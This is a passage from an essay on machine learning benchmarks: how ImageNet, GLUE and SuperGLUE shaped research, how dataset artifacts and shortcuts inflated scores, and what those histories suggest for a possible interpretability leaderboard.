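The mechanism they propose is career incentives. When a paper's importance depends on beating the best score, the safest plan is to take the current leader and improve it slightly. Researchers then overlook a method's other strengths. In the early days of machine learning, papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method got credit for learning from little data. Tables that list only final accuracy have largely replaced it. Networks grew larger, needed more data and became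 harder to explain, without any penalty to their benchmark scores. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, adds that the opacity of deep networks in turn increased the reliance on benchmarks, because reviewers found it harder to judge such networks by anything except a score.

The publication counts show that the field narrowed, but not that benchmarks caused it, and Koch and Peterson's own history gives reasons for doubt. DARPA held its first speech competition of this kind in 1987, and for the next 25 years decision trees, Bayesian methods, support vector machines and neural networks all flourished under benchmarking. Around 2012, graphics chips and very large datasets became available, and neural networks could use both far better than rival methods could. Google and Facebook then invested in building bigger networks. Some of the flat lines may reflect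 researchers leaving methods that worked less well. There is no AI field without benchmarks to use as a comparison, and Koch and Peterson call it "unanswerable" whether such a monoculture is better or worse at producing knowledge.

The 1987 competition also shows how a benchmark can widen a field. It compared a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University with a statistical one from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as dumb engineering, but it won narrowly that year and clearly the next, when five more teams joined. Without the test, prestigious researchers would probably have kept ignoring it.

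Leaderboards could do more harm to a young field in one respect. By 2012 the rivals of deep learning had textbooks and working software, and people still use those methods today. An approach to interpretability that nobody has invented yet may never appear if newcomers spend their first years improving a circuit score. Interpretability is also meant to produce understanding, which a benchmark win doesn't guarantee. Koch and Peterson discuss AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It won a long-running contest for structural biologists, yet they report that biologists are no closer to knowing how proteins fold. Biologists can still use the predicted shapes, but an interpretability method that topped a benchmark without helping people understand the network would have failed at its purpose.

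On the other hand, AI fared badly as a young field without benchmarks. Koch and Peterson describe three decades in which rival schools formed around famous founders, showed off programs on toy problems and had no way to settle their disagreements, until the funding collapsed. They even suggest that sociology, which has little consensus, might gain from more benchmarking. Researchers can also crowd into one approach without a leaderboard, as interpretability researchers did with sparse autoencoders.

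A benchmark probably narrows a field more when more depends on the score. According to Koch and Peterson, a leading result became nearly a requirement for publishing at the major machine learning venues. If reviewers are free to ignore an interpretability leaderboard, it is unlikely to produce a monoculture, but also unlikely to steer the field very far.

### Checking published results instead

Researchers can also make a field more rigorous by repeating one another's work. BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, organised a reproducibility challenge for 2026 in which entrants chose a published paper and tested how well its findings held up. They could strengthen the paper's simple baselines, remove parts of its method to see which ones produced the gains, try the method on other models or datasets, or measure its results differently, for instance by asking whether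 people found them useful.

One of the papers the organisers cite, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, is named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. Several popular interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* therefore asks for random baselines and effect sizes, in a paper of at most six pages. The challenge also welcomes negative results, which are usually hard to publish.

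Entries were due at the end of July and decisions on 8 September, with the workshop to follow in Budapest in late October. It is too soon to tell whether the challenge has changed anyone's view of a method. The call includes no leaderboard task alongside the challenge, although the 2025 workshop ran one based on *MIB*. Aaron Mueller, the first author of *MIB*, is one of the organisers, so they evidently don't see the challenge and a leaderboard as opposed.

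A challenge of this kind can find faults that a leaderboard would miss, because entrants can design their tests after seeing the claim, while a leaderboard's test has to be fixed in advance. Nainani and colleagues did this kind of work when they tried the Mary-and-John circuit on altered sentences. But replication depends on volunteers, who choose which papers to check, and a newcomer could not learn which method to use from twenty careful replications of twenty different papers.

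## How ImageNet changed vision research

The winning error rate in ImageNet's annual challenge fell from 28% to about 2% between 2010 and 2017, and people on both sides of the dispute over interpretability accept that vision research changed greatly in those years. But besides ranking entries, the challenge provided more than a million labelled photographs. It also came just as graphics processors were becoming practical for training neural networks, and the winning networks proved useful for many other tasks. An interpretability leaderboard might offer a ranking without any of these other advantages, so it matters how much of the progress in vision the ranking caused.

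### The dataset and the challenge

Fei-Fei Li, then an early-career computer scientist, began working on the idea for ImageNet in 2006, when most of her colleagues were trying to improve algorithms rather than data. She had helped assemble Caltech 101, a popular 2003 dataset of 9,146 images in 101 object categories. Some categories had only 31 images, so researchers usually trained on 30 or fewer per category, or about 3,000 in all. The images also had unusually little clutter, and the objects in them faced the same way. In 2008 Nicolas Pinto, David Cox and James DiCarlo showed that a simple imitation of the brain's first stage of visual processing could compete with the best systems on Caltech 101, but failed to tell cars from planes once the objects varied in position, size and angle.

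Li's team took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They searched the web for each category, using synonyms and translations, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to check the results. Russakovsky and colleagues describe how a worker saw a definition and a set of candidate pictures and marked those that contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture, and harder categories, such as "Burmese cat", needed more votes than easier ones, such as "cat". Independent checkers reviewed 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the labels were correct on average. By April 2010, about 49,000 workers had checked more than 160 million candidate images.

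The challenge used 1,000 of the categories, including 90 breeds of dog. From 2012 on, entrants had 1,281,167 training images, roughly 400 times as many as Caltech 101 usually provided, and the organisers scored them on 100,000 test images. Since a photograph of a strawberry in a bowl carries only one label, each program could make five guesses, and it was wrong only if none of them matched:

$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j \le 5} d(c_{ij}, C_i)$$

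Here $C_i$ is the label of image $i$, $c_{ij}$ is the program's $j$-th guess, and $d$ is 0 if the two match and 1 otherwise. The rule is generous because any of the five guesses can match. The 2010 winner's guesses included the right label for 71.8% of images, but its first guess was right for only 52.9%.

The errors below come from Russakovsky and colleagues up to 2014 and from ImageNet's *ILSVRC2017 overview* (2017) after that.

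| Year | Winning top-5 error | Reduction from previous year | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | Hand-designed features with a linear classifier |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | Hand-designed features with a linear classifier |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% | AlexNet, a convolutional neural network |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | Several convolutional networks, averaged |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% | GoogLeNet, a deeper convolutional network |
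| 2015 | 3.6% | 46% | ResNet, with over 100 layers |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 17% | Several convolutional networks, averaged |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 23% | SENet, a further refinement |

Eleven teams entered the ImageNet challenge in 2010, four in 2011 and six in 2012. The number rose to 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014, but these counts include teams that entered only a new task, which was to find every object in a picture. In 2017, 29 of 38 teams had error rates below 5%, and the organisers announced in ImageNet's *beyond ilsvrc* (2017) that that year's challenge would be the last.

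Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, a convolutional network, at the University of Toronto. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors all over an image, then applies further detectors to their output, layer by layer. It learns what to detect from the training images, whereas earlier winners relied on features that people had designed, such as summaries of the edges in each patch. The runner-up in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, which was 9.8 percentage points higher than AlexNet's 16.4%, a difference of about 9,800 test images. The better-known error rate of 15.3% is for a version of AlexNet that also trained on pictures from the rest of ImageNet.

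The runner-up to AlexNet in the 2012 challenge had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the winner's the year before. The data had changed a little between the two years, but without AlexNet the 2012 challenge would have shown almost no progress.

### What the ranking contributed

The best evidence that the ImageNet ranking mattered is how quickly it changed researchers' minds. In 2011, Hinton asked colleagues what would convince them that neural networks were the future. Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher and a sceptic, suggested PASCAL VOC, an established contest with 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images. Hinton thought its dataset was too small, so Malik proposed ImageNet. Malik and Hinton had thus agreed on a test before either knew the result. By 2013, most of the leading entries in the ImageNet challenge were convolutional networks.

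Dan Cireşan and colleagues at the Swiss institute IDSIA had built convolutional networks that won four image competitions between May 2011 and September 2012. The AlexNet paper calls their earlier network "somewhat similar". These competitions covered narrower problems, such as traffic signs and handwritten Chinese characters, and most vision researchers kept using hand-designed features despite these wins. A win on ImageNet was harder to dismiss as a special case because the challenge covered a thousand kinds of everyday object.

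This supports the claim that the ranking made the field switch to convolutional networks sooner than it otherwise would have. It doesn't explain why those networks were better, and the field would probably have discovered their advantage anyway. Speech recognition had already begun to move to neural networks by 2012, without help from ImageNet.

The ranking may also have driven the improvement that followed. The classification training set stayed the same from 2012 to 2017, so error fell from 16.4% to 2.3% without more labelled images from the organisers. The largest proportional reductions came in 2014 and 2015, after many more teams had joined. But the teams had more computing power each year, and Google and Microsoft, which won in those two years, had commercial reasons to build better networks. The yearly scores alone don't show how much each influence contributed.

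Russakovsky and colleagues separated the effect of more training data from the effect of better methods on the task of finding every object in a picture. The winning average precision (higher is better) rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014, but the organisers had also released more training data. When a team from the University of Amsterdam retrained its 2013 system on the 2014 data without changing anything else, its score rose from 22.6% to 26.3%, a gain of 3.7 points. The team's new 2014 system scored 32.0% on the same data, so a year's work on the method added another 5.7 points.

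This is unusually clean evidence that better methods mattered more than extra data at that point. It doesn't show whether the researchers improved their method to climb the ranking or to follow up AlexNet, as they would have done without a contest.

### What the images and the processors contributed

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made a comparison that isolates the effect of the training images fairly well. They trained a network much like AlexNet from scratch on Caltech 101, using 30 images per category, and it identified 46.5% of the test images correctly. When they instead trained the same network on ImageNet and then retrained only its final layer on those 30 images per category, it identified 86.5%. The best previous system had reached about 81%.

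The network design and the test were the same both times, and only the ImageNet training differed. Without it, the kind of network that won in 2012 would have lost to hand-designed features by about 35 percentage points. Someone who ran the experiment on Caltech 101 in 2010 could reasonably have concluded that large neural networks were a dead end for vision. The comparison probably overstates the gap a little, because a designer working only with Caltech 101 would have chosen a smaller network.

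ImageNet may not have needed to be as large as it was. Minyoung Huh, Pulkit Agrawal and Alexei Efros found in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (2016) that a network trained on half as many images per category produced features almost as useful for other tasks. Half of ImageNet is still about 200 times as large as the usual Caltech 101 training set, so the finding fits the view that earlier datasets were far too small.

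The evidence that AlexNet needed graphics processors is mostly arithmetic. Krizhevsky trained it in his bedroom on two gaming cards that had cost $500 each at launch, and one training run took five to six days. Cireşan's group had found that a graphics processor made its own network about 60 times faster than an ordinary processor did. If the same factor applied to AlexNet, a single run on an ordinary processor would have taken about eleven months, and Krizhevsky spent much of 2012 adjusting the network's settings between runs. Three people at a university could not have spread the work over many ordinary machines, as a large company could have.

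The processors were not sufficient, though. Researchers had been training networks on graphics cards since 2006, and the network that scored 46.5% on Caltech 101 had access to the same kind of hardware as the one that scored 86.5%. The images and the processors both seem to have been necessary. Each made the other useful, so it makes little sense to credit either with a percentage of the progress.

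The dataset is also separable from the contest. Li's team presented ImageNet in 2009, a year before the first challenge. Krizhevsky could have trained his network on it and published the result without any ranking. Other researchers would then have had to judge the result without the runner-up's 26.2% error rate for comparison.

### Features for other tasks

The Caltech experiment also shows why ImageNet affected people who never entered the challenge. A network trained to distinguish a thousand kinds of object contains detectors for features such as edges, textures, fur and wheels that other researchers could reuse. A laboratory with a few thousand photographs could download a trained network, retrain part of it and outperform methods its field had refined for years. Ross Girshick and colleagues did this in 2014 to find objects in images from PASCAL VOC, the contest Hinton had thought too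 small, and improved on the best earlier result by more than 30%.

How widely networks were reused did not exactly match their ranking. VGGNet, from the University of Oxford, came second to GoogLeNet in the 2014 classification task, with an error of 7.3% against 6.7%. VGGNet's simple, regular design made it one of the most widely reused networks of the decade.

Later work showed that ImageNet features were not always needed. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), Kaiming He, Girshick and Piotr Dollár trained object-detection networks from scratch on COCO, a dataset with more than 100,000 labelled training images. These networks took longer to train but eventually matched ones that had started from ImageNet features. The features therefore saved researchers time and labels, which mattered most where labels were scarce.

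ImageNet entries were networks that others could build into their own work. Few benchmarks have such a by-product, since a leaderboard entry is normally only evidence about a method. The possibility of reuse gave teams a reason to publish their networks and outsiders a reason to care who was winning.

### Whether the gains carried over

For some years, networks with better ImageNet scores also made better starting points for other tasks, so the scores were informative beyond ImageNet. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2019), Simon Kornblith, Jonathon Shlens and Quoc Le tested 16 networks on 12 other image datasets, including food, pets, flowers and Caltech 101. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other datasets was 0.99 when they left each network's features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top, and 0.96 when they retrained the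 whole network.

These figures are about as high as such correlations get, but some training techniques that raised a network's ImageNet score made its fixed features worse for other tasks. On two small datasets of car and aircraft models, starting from ImageNet features helped very little. The 12 datasets were also fairly similar to ImageNet, since most contained ordinary photographs that researchers had collected to compare methods. Kornblith later worked with Alex Fang and Ludwig Schmidt to study datasets collected for practical purposes, such as satellite and wildlife camera images. On several of these, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were not consistently better.

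Stevens (2025) extended the question to current models and to ecology with *BioBench*, which combines nine tasks, such as naming plankton from microscope images, recognising individual beluga whales and classifying what animals are doing in drone video. Stevens compared 46 trained models by keeping each one's features fixed and fitting a simple classifier for every task. Across all 46 models, Spearman's rank correlation ($\rho$) between ImageNet accuracy and the average BioBench score was 0.55, where 1 means that both tests put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Among models above 75% on ImageNet it was 0.42, and on three individual tasks it fell below 0.25.

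Stevens concludes that ImageNet has stopped being a trustworthy guide for scientific images. The low correlations do mean that a biologist choosing among good models learns little from their ImageNet scores. The fall above 75% is weaker evidence, because a correlation usually shrinks when one looks only at the top of the range. If ImageNet accuracy predicts ecology scores equally well everywhere, and $r$ is the ordinary correlation across all models, the correlation in a selected group is

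$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

where $u$ is the spread of ImageNet scores in the group divided by the spread among all the models. With $r = 0.55$ and a spread 30% narrower, $r'$ is 0.42. Rank correlations behave in much the same way. The best models of the 11 families in the study run from 34% to 89% on ImageNet, so a cut at 75% probably removes far more than 30% of the spread. The whole fall could therefore come from the selection, without ImageNet having become any less informative at the top.

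The ranking of general models on an individual task also means little when they all nearly fail it. In recognising beluga whales, for example, no family's best overall model scores above 9.2 out of 100, while the best specialised system scores 66.5.

Stevens also estimates that ImageNet ranks the worse of two models higher about 22% of the time, and about 30% of the time among the better models, using the formula $\frac{1}{2}(1-\rho)$. That formula is exact for Kendall's rank correlation, which counts pairs directly. With Spearman's $\rho$ and roughly normal scores, the two error rates would be nearer 31% and 36%. ImageNet agrees more closely with BioBench when one compares only the best model from each of the 11 families. The rank correlation is then about 0.9, and the two leaders on ImageNet, SigLIP 2 and SigLIP, also lead on BioBench.

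The contrast with 2019 probably has more to do with which models the researchers compared than with any threshold at 75%. Kornblith, Shlens and Le compared networks that were all trained on ImageNet, with accuracies from about 72% to 81%, and found a near-perfect correlation within that narrow range, which includes 75%. Many of Stevens's models were trained on other material, such as captioned web pictures or photographs of organisms. BioCLIP 2, which specialises in living things, scores 80.0% on ImageNet and 41.7 on BioBench, while AIMv2, a general model, scores 86.7% and 36.9. When models are trained on different material, one general score cannot show which of them suits a particular job.

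A benchmark's score can therefore be a good proxy while everyone works in a similar way and become a poor one later, even if the benchmark doesn't change. This suggests that organisers of an interpretability benchmark would need to keep checking whether winning methods also help with problems outside it, even if the correlation is high in the first few years. Whether scores hold up on new photographs of the same kind is a separate question, which researchers examined by re-creating ImageNet's test set.

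### What interpretability has and lacks

Ordinary people could answer ImageNet's labelling questions in a second, so the organisers could pay 49,000 strangers for a million answers. Interpretability researchers can't do the same, because ordinary people can't tell which attention heads carry out a task. Even specialists can be unsure after a long investigation, as Wang and colleagues' work on one sentence pattern showed.

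InterpBench provides networks built to contain a chosen mechanism, so the correct description of each one is known. Hundreds of thousands of such networks could be used for training as well as testing. Researchers could train a program to take in a network's weights and output a description of its mechanism, much as AlexNet took in pixels and output a label. Such a collection would be the closest counterpart to ImageNet. However, Furman's worry about artificial networks would apply more strongly, since a program trained on them might recognise only artificial mechanisms. A benchmark with only a few tasks and a scoring rule could show which existing method is best, but it would not improve any method the way more labelled images improved neural networks.

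Hardware is less of an obstacle for interpretability research, since many experiments fit on a single graphics card and companies publish the weights of capable models for anyone to study. Interpretability also already has reusable products, and it didn't need a contest to produce them. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, so that other researchers would not have to train their own. These autoencoders are probably not as useful as ImageNet features were, given how poorly they did against plain neurons in *MIB*.

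The hardest condition to judge is whether interpretability already has an unrecognised method like AlexNet. Convolutional networks had existed since the 1980s, and they improved greatly with more data and faster processors. ImageNet provided the data and then made the improvement obvious. If no current interpretability method improves in this way with scale, a leaderboard may show no progress, as ImageNet's would have in 2012 without AlexNet, when the best other entry was no better than the previous year's winner. Researchers would still learn from such a result that their methods had stalled.

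Interpretability research once led directly to better results on ImageNet. Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to display the patterns that activate each layer of a network, and used it to find faults in AlexNet's early layers. Some detectors responded only to very coarse or very fine detail, and others showed artefacts from sampling the image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus made the first detectors smaller and spaced them more closely, and the top-5 error of a single network fell by 1.7 percentage points. Clarifai, the company Zeiler founded, won the 2013 challenge with networks from this line of work. Trying different detector sizes might have led to the same fix without the displays. But the case shows that interpretability researchers can sometimes use their explanations to improve a network and measure the improvement on another field's benchmark.

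Researchers could still test part of what caused ImageNet's effect on vision research. They could retrain the 2011 winner and AlexNet, a neural network, on 1%, 10% and all of the challenge's images, with several amounts of computing time, and see where AlexNet overtakes the 2011 winner. This would be inexpensive today and would measure how the effects of the images and the processors combined. It would not measure the effect of the ranking, because the ranking influenced people rather than programs, and nobody can rerun 2012 without it.

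A new trial could test whether public leaderboards lead to better methods. A funder could release twenty interpretability problems of similar difficulty, all with the same networks, data and scoring code, and choose ten at random to have a public leaderboard. After two years, judges who did not know which ten had leaderboards would test the resulting methods on networks that no team had seen. Ideas would spread between the two groups, and twenty problems is a small sample. But if the problems with leaderboards had attracted more teams without producing better methods, the organisers would have good reason to spend their money on data instead.

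## How GLUE was saturated

In July 2019, about fifteen months after GLUE appeared, the best model's score passed the benchmark's estimate of human performance. The ImageNet challenge, by comparison, ran for eight years. GLUE may have been saturated so quickly because language models had made a great advance, or because the test was easy to pass without understanding much English. The organisers of an interpretability benchmark would face the same question if a method came close to the ceiling within a year.

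### Nine tasks and one score

Wang and colleagues built GLUE from nine existing datasets. Two tasks use single sentences. In one, a program judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in the other, whether a film review is favourable. Three tasks require it to judge how close two texts are in meaning, and one of these uses pairs of questions from the website Quora. The other four are inference tasks, most of which involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. The largest of these, MultiNLI, has 393,000 training pairs. The smallest, WNLI, has 634 and tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to.

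The GLUE score is a plain average:

$$\text{GLUE} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{t=1}^{9} s_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the score on task $t$, out of 100. Every task counts equally, whatever its size. WNLI has 146 test pairs and the Quora task has 391,000, so one WNLI pair affects the GLUE score about as much as 2,700 Quora question pairs.

Entrants upload their programs' answers to a website, which scores them. For four of the nine tasks, the test labels had never been public. The designers also wrote a diagnostic set of 1,100 sentence pairs and tagged each with the kind of reasoning it requires. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the second does not imply the first. The website reports results on the diagnostic set but doesn't count them in the ranking. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformed guessing, language researchers averaged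 0.80 on a sample of the set, and the best program at launch scored 0.28.

### Passing the human baseline

GLUE had no overall human score when it launched. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, estimated one by hiring online workers without special training. The workers practised on 20 examples of each task and then labelled up to 500 test items. The majority answers of five workers scored 87.1 on average.

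In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced a harder successor to GLUE after programs had nearly caught up with people on the original. They invited proposals, received about 30, and selected eight tasks that people could do but BERT, Google's leading language model of 2018, could not yet do well. Two of the eight were the hardest tasks in GLUE. People scored 89.8 on SuperGLUE.

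| Benchmark | Date | System | Score | Gap to human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | Baseline trained only on the tasks, apart from word vectors | 63.9 | −23.2 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | Best launch baseline, using ELMo | 70.0 | −17.1 |
| GLUE | June 2018 | GPT | 72.8 | −14.3 |
| GLUE | October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 | −6.6 |
| GLUE | May 2019 | MT-DNN | 83.9 | −3.2 |
| GLUE | July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 | +1.3 |
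| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | BERT with extra training | 71.5 | −18.3 |
| SuperGLUE | October 2019 | T5 | 88.9 | −0.9 |
| SuperGLUE | January 2021 | DeBERTa | 90.3 | +0.5 |

The final gains on GLUE depended heavily on WNLI, one of its nine tasks. In May 2019, no program beat the 65.1% that comes from always giving the more common answer on WNLI, while people scored 95.9%. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, calls the WNLI data problematic and leaves it out of its own average. On the other eight tasks, programs had already matched people, with MT-DNN averaging 86.2 and people 85.9. Then researchers found a way to generate extra training examples for WNLI, and the best score on it rose to 90.4%. The gain came from only about 37 more correct answers on the test, but it added 2.8 points to the GLUE score, more than half of the rise between May and July.

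The human score was also a modest target. On the Quora task, the workers did much worse than BERT, which had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write instructions that matched Quora's labels, so BERT's advantage probably came from learning how Quora labels questions. When they kept only the items that all five workers agreed on, the human lead over BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. This comparison favours people because it drops the items they found hard, but BERT's score rose by only 3 points on the same items.

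SuperGLUE's human scores have a similar weakness. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) calls them unreliable and notes that some rest on 100 test items per task. The workers got a perfect score on two tasks, but 100 correct answers out of 100 are compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. DeBERTa's half-point lead therefore does not show that it was better than people, even at SuperGLUE's tasks.

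### Whether GLUE steered research

The decisive advance was pretraining, in which a model learns to predict words in a large collection of ordinary text. The model then trains briefly on labelled examples for a particular task. GLUE supplied none of the pretraining text, whereas the ImageNet challenge supplied the photographs that made AlexNet work.

When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on at most 500 labelled examples per task, or 4,500 in all, it scored 68.5. The baseline, which lacked this kind of pretraining on outside text, scored 63.9 with about 950,000 labelled examples. BERT was also a larger network with a newer design, so the outside text doesn't explain the whole difference, but GLUE's own training data evidently contributed little to the advance.

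GLUE can hardly have prompted the idea either. ELMo, a pretrained model, existed before GLUE and was used in its launch baselines, and OpenAI released GPT only two months after the GLUE paper. But Wang and colleagues did design a test that would reward the idea. They correctly predicted that the tasks with few training examples would eventually make programs without outside knowledge uncompetitive.

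GLUE may have had more influence after BERT, when several companies competed for the top of the ranking. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how researchers came to treat GLUE as a general marker of progress. But SuperGLUE's designers attribute the later gains largely to bigger models, more computing power and more text, which companies also had commercial reasons to pursue. There is good evidence that GLUE measured the advance, but only weak evidence that it steered researchers towards it.

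GLUE's rules helped in one respect by allowing any kind of model and almost any training data, which let pretrained models compete. A leaderboard tied to GPT-2 small, by contrast, would exclude Gao's sparse networks.

### Two experiments on shortcuts

A month before GLUE appeared, *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that programs could score well on two similar inference datasets, MultiNLI and SNLI, without doing any inference. To create these datasets, organisers showed paid workers a sentence, the premise, and asked them to write three more: one that must be true if the premise is, one that might be true, and one that must be false. The program has to classify each new sentence as one of these three kinds.

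Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences without the premises. It should have done no better than chance, because whether a sentence follows from its premise depends on both.

| Test set | Always choosing the commonest label | Classifier without the premise |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, familiar kinds of text | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, new kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

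The workers' wording gave clues to whether a sentence was true or false. Many workers wrote false sentences quickly by adding a word such as "nobody" or "never". They wrote true ones by making the premise vaguer, so that a dog on a beach became an animal outdoors. The instructions for SNLI may have encouraged this vagueness, since their example turned two dogs running through a field into "There are animals outdoors."

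Some of the classifier's correct answers were lucky guesses. If the clues fully determine the answers to some items and the classifier guesses the rest, the clues determine about half of the answers in SNLI and 30% in MultiNLI. Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading inference programs separately on the items the classifier got right and the items it got wrong. The best program scored 93.4% and 72.7% respectively on SNLI, and 87.6% and 64.1% on MultiNLI's familiar kinds of text. The items without helpful clues may also be harder for other reasons. Even 64.1% is far better than guessing, so the programs did use the premise, but their overall scores overstated how well they used it.

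GLUE's designers knew about this problem. Samuel Bowman worked on both papers, and the team ran the same kind of classifier on GLUE's diagnostic set, where it scored close to chance. They still included MultiNLI in the main score. Hiding its test labels did not remove the clues, because the same kind of worker had written the test sentences.

Language models, like hurried people, leave these clues in the sentences they write. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeats the experiment on model-written sentences and finds that a classifier can again do well without the premise. An interpretability benchmark with model-written test material would need the same check.

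McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for a shortcut that uses both sentences. They suspected that programs label a sentence as following from the premise whenever the premise contains all its words. In MultiNLI's training data, this rule gives the right answer in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies.

Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. All the pairs satisfy the word-overlap rule or a narrower version of it, but the rule gives the right answer for only half of them. For instance, "The judge called the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer called the judge." McCoy and colleagues trained four programs on MultiNLI, including a version of BERT that scored about 84% on it. On HANS, all four were nearly always right on the pairs where the rule works, but mostly scored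 below 10% on the rest, where random guessing would score 50%. BERT got every pair wrong that swapped the subject and object, as in the example above.

HANS is somewhat hard for people too. Online workers averaged 76%, but they did about as well where the rule works (75%) as where it fails (77%), so following the rule doesn't explain their mistakes. Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples of the same 30 types to MultiNLI's training data. BERT now did very well on HANS, while its MultiNLI score rose from 84.1% to 84.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. MultiNLI scores therefore did not distinguish the two versions of BERT, even though the new one had largely stopped relying on word overlap. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports a similar result for SNLI. Its method gives less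 weight to training examples that a program can solve without the premise, and removing that step lowers SNLI accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

When McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the extra training, BERT handled several of them well but got 0% on pairs where a passive premise, such as one saying the lawyer "was advised by the actor", implied the second sentence. The extra examples still included many passives where the second sentence did not follow, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that passives never imply anything.

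### What a sound benchmark needs

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) described all eight SuperGLUE tasks as effectively saturated and set out four criteria for a better benchmark. A higher score should be strong evidence of greater ability at the task. The labels should be correct and unambiguous. The test should be large or hard enough to detect any improvement worth having. It should not favour programs with harmful social biases.

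They argue against the popular remedy of building tests from items that current programs get wrong. A new program can get the top score on such a test by making different mistakes from the old one, even if it doesn't make fewer. HANS partly avoids this problem because McCoy and colleagues specified the faulty rule in advance and included equal numbers of sentence pairs where the rule works and where it fails.

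Suppose an interpretability suite copied GLUE's design. Each of its nine tasks would be a behaviour of one small language model, such as completing the Mary-and-John sentence. Entrants would submit a circuit for each behaviour. Organisers would measure each circuit's faithfulness on 1,000 hidden sentences of the same form, then average the nine results.

The suite would probably fail on validity, because a circuit can match the model on one sentence form but not another, as the Mary-and-John circuit did. The organisers would need to hide some of the forms from entrants. They could also borrow Gururangan and colleagues' method by entering circuits that nobody derived from the trained network, such as the same number of random heads. If these circuits score well, entrants can pass the task without interpreting anything.

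The suite has more reliable labels than GLUE, because its reference is the network's own outputs, which contain no labelling mistakes. But people would still disagree about what an explanation should include. Bowman and Dahl ask whether eating a burrito implies eating a sandwich, and it is similarly unclear whether an explanation should include the heads that make "Mary" less likely. Organisers can settle this by choosing a definition and telling entrants what it is.

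Statistical power would be the interpretability suite's worst problem. Bowman and Dahl point out that going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but takes far more test data to detect. They say it takes about 100 times as much, although the ordinary formula for sampling error gives a factor of about 12. They estimate that 500,000 language examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. More sentences for the interpretability suite would cost almost nothing, but they wouldn't help much, because the suite covers only nine behaviours and is meant to show which method works on behaviours in general. If the difference between two methods varies across behaviours with a standard deviation of 10 points, one method needs an average lead of nearly 8 points across the nine before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Detecting a lead of 1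 point would take about 400 behaviours.

SuperGLUE entrants had to run a test for social bias to see their other results, but a large majority of papers left it out. Although social bias has no close counterpart in a suite of circuits, organisers who report results on unfamiliar sentence forms as an optional extra should expect papers to omit them too, so those results need to count in the ranking.

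### Sixty benchmarks in 2026

GLUE's fate is common. Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation by comparing the best score on a benchmark, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of test items. $R$ is the gap between the two models relative to the uncertainty in their scores. When the gap is small, $S$ is close to 1. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they call high saturation, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or more.

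The count of 29 depends on an unusual formula for sampling error. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of test items, $n$, with $\sqrt{n}$ so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate. This treats a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100. If the top model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth scores 88%, the index is about 0.8. With the standard formula it would be close to zero, because 10,000 items are enough to distinguish the two models. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to $n$, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of the study's five bands. The ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

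The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Age and test set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a model that combined all the factors. The result for size follows partly from the formula for the saturation index, because a larger test set reduces uncertainty, which lowers the index for the same gap.

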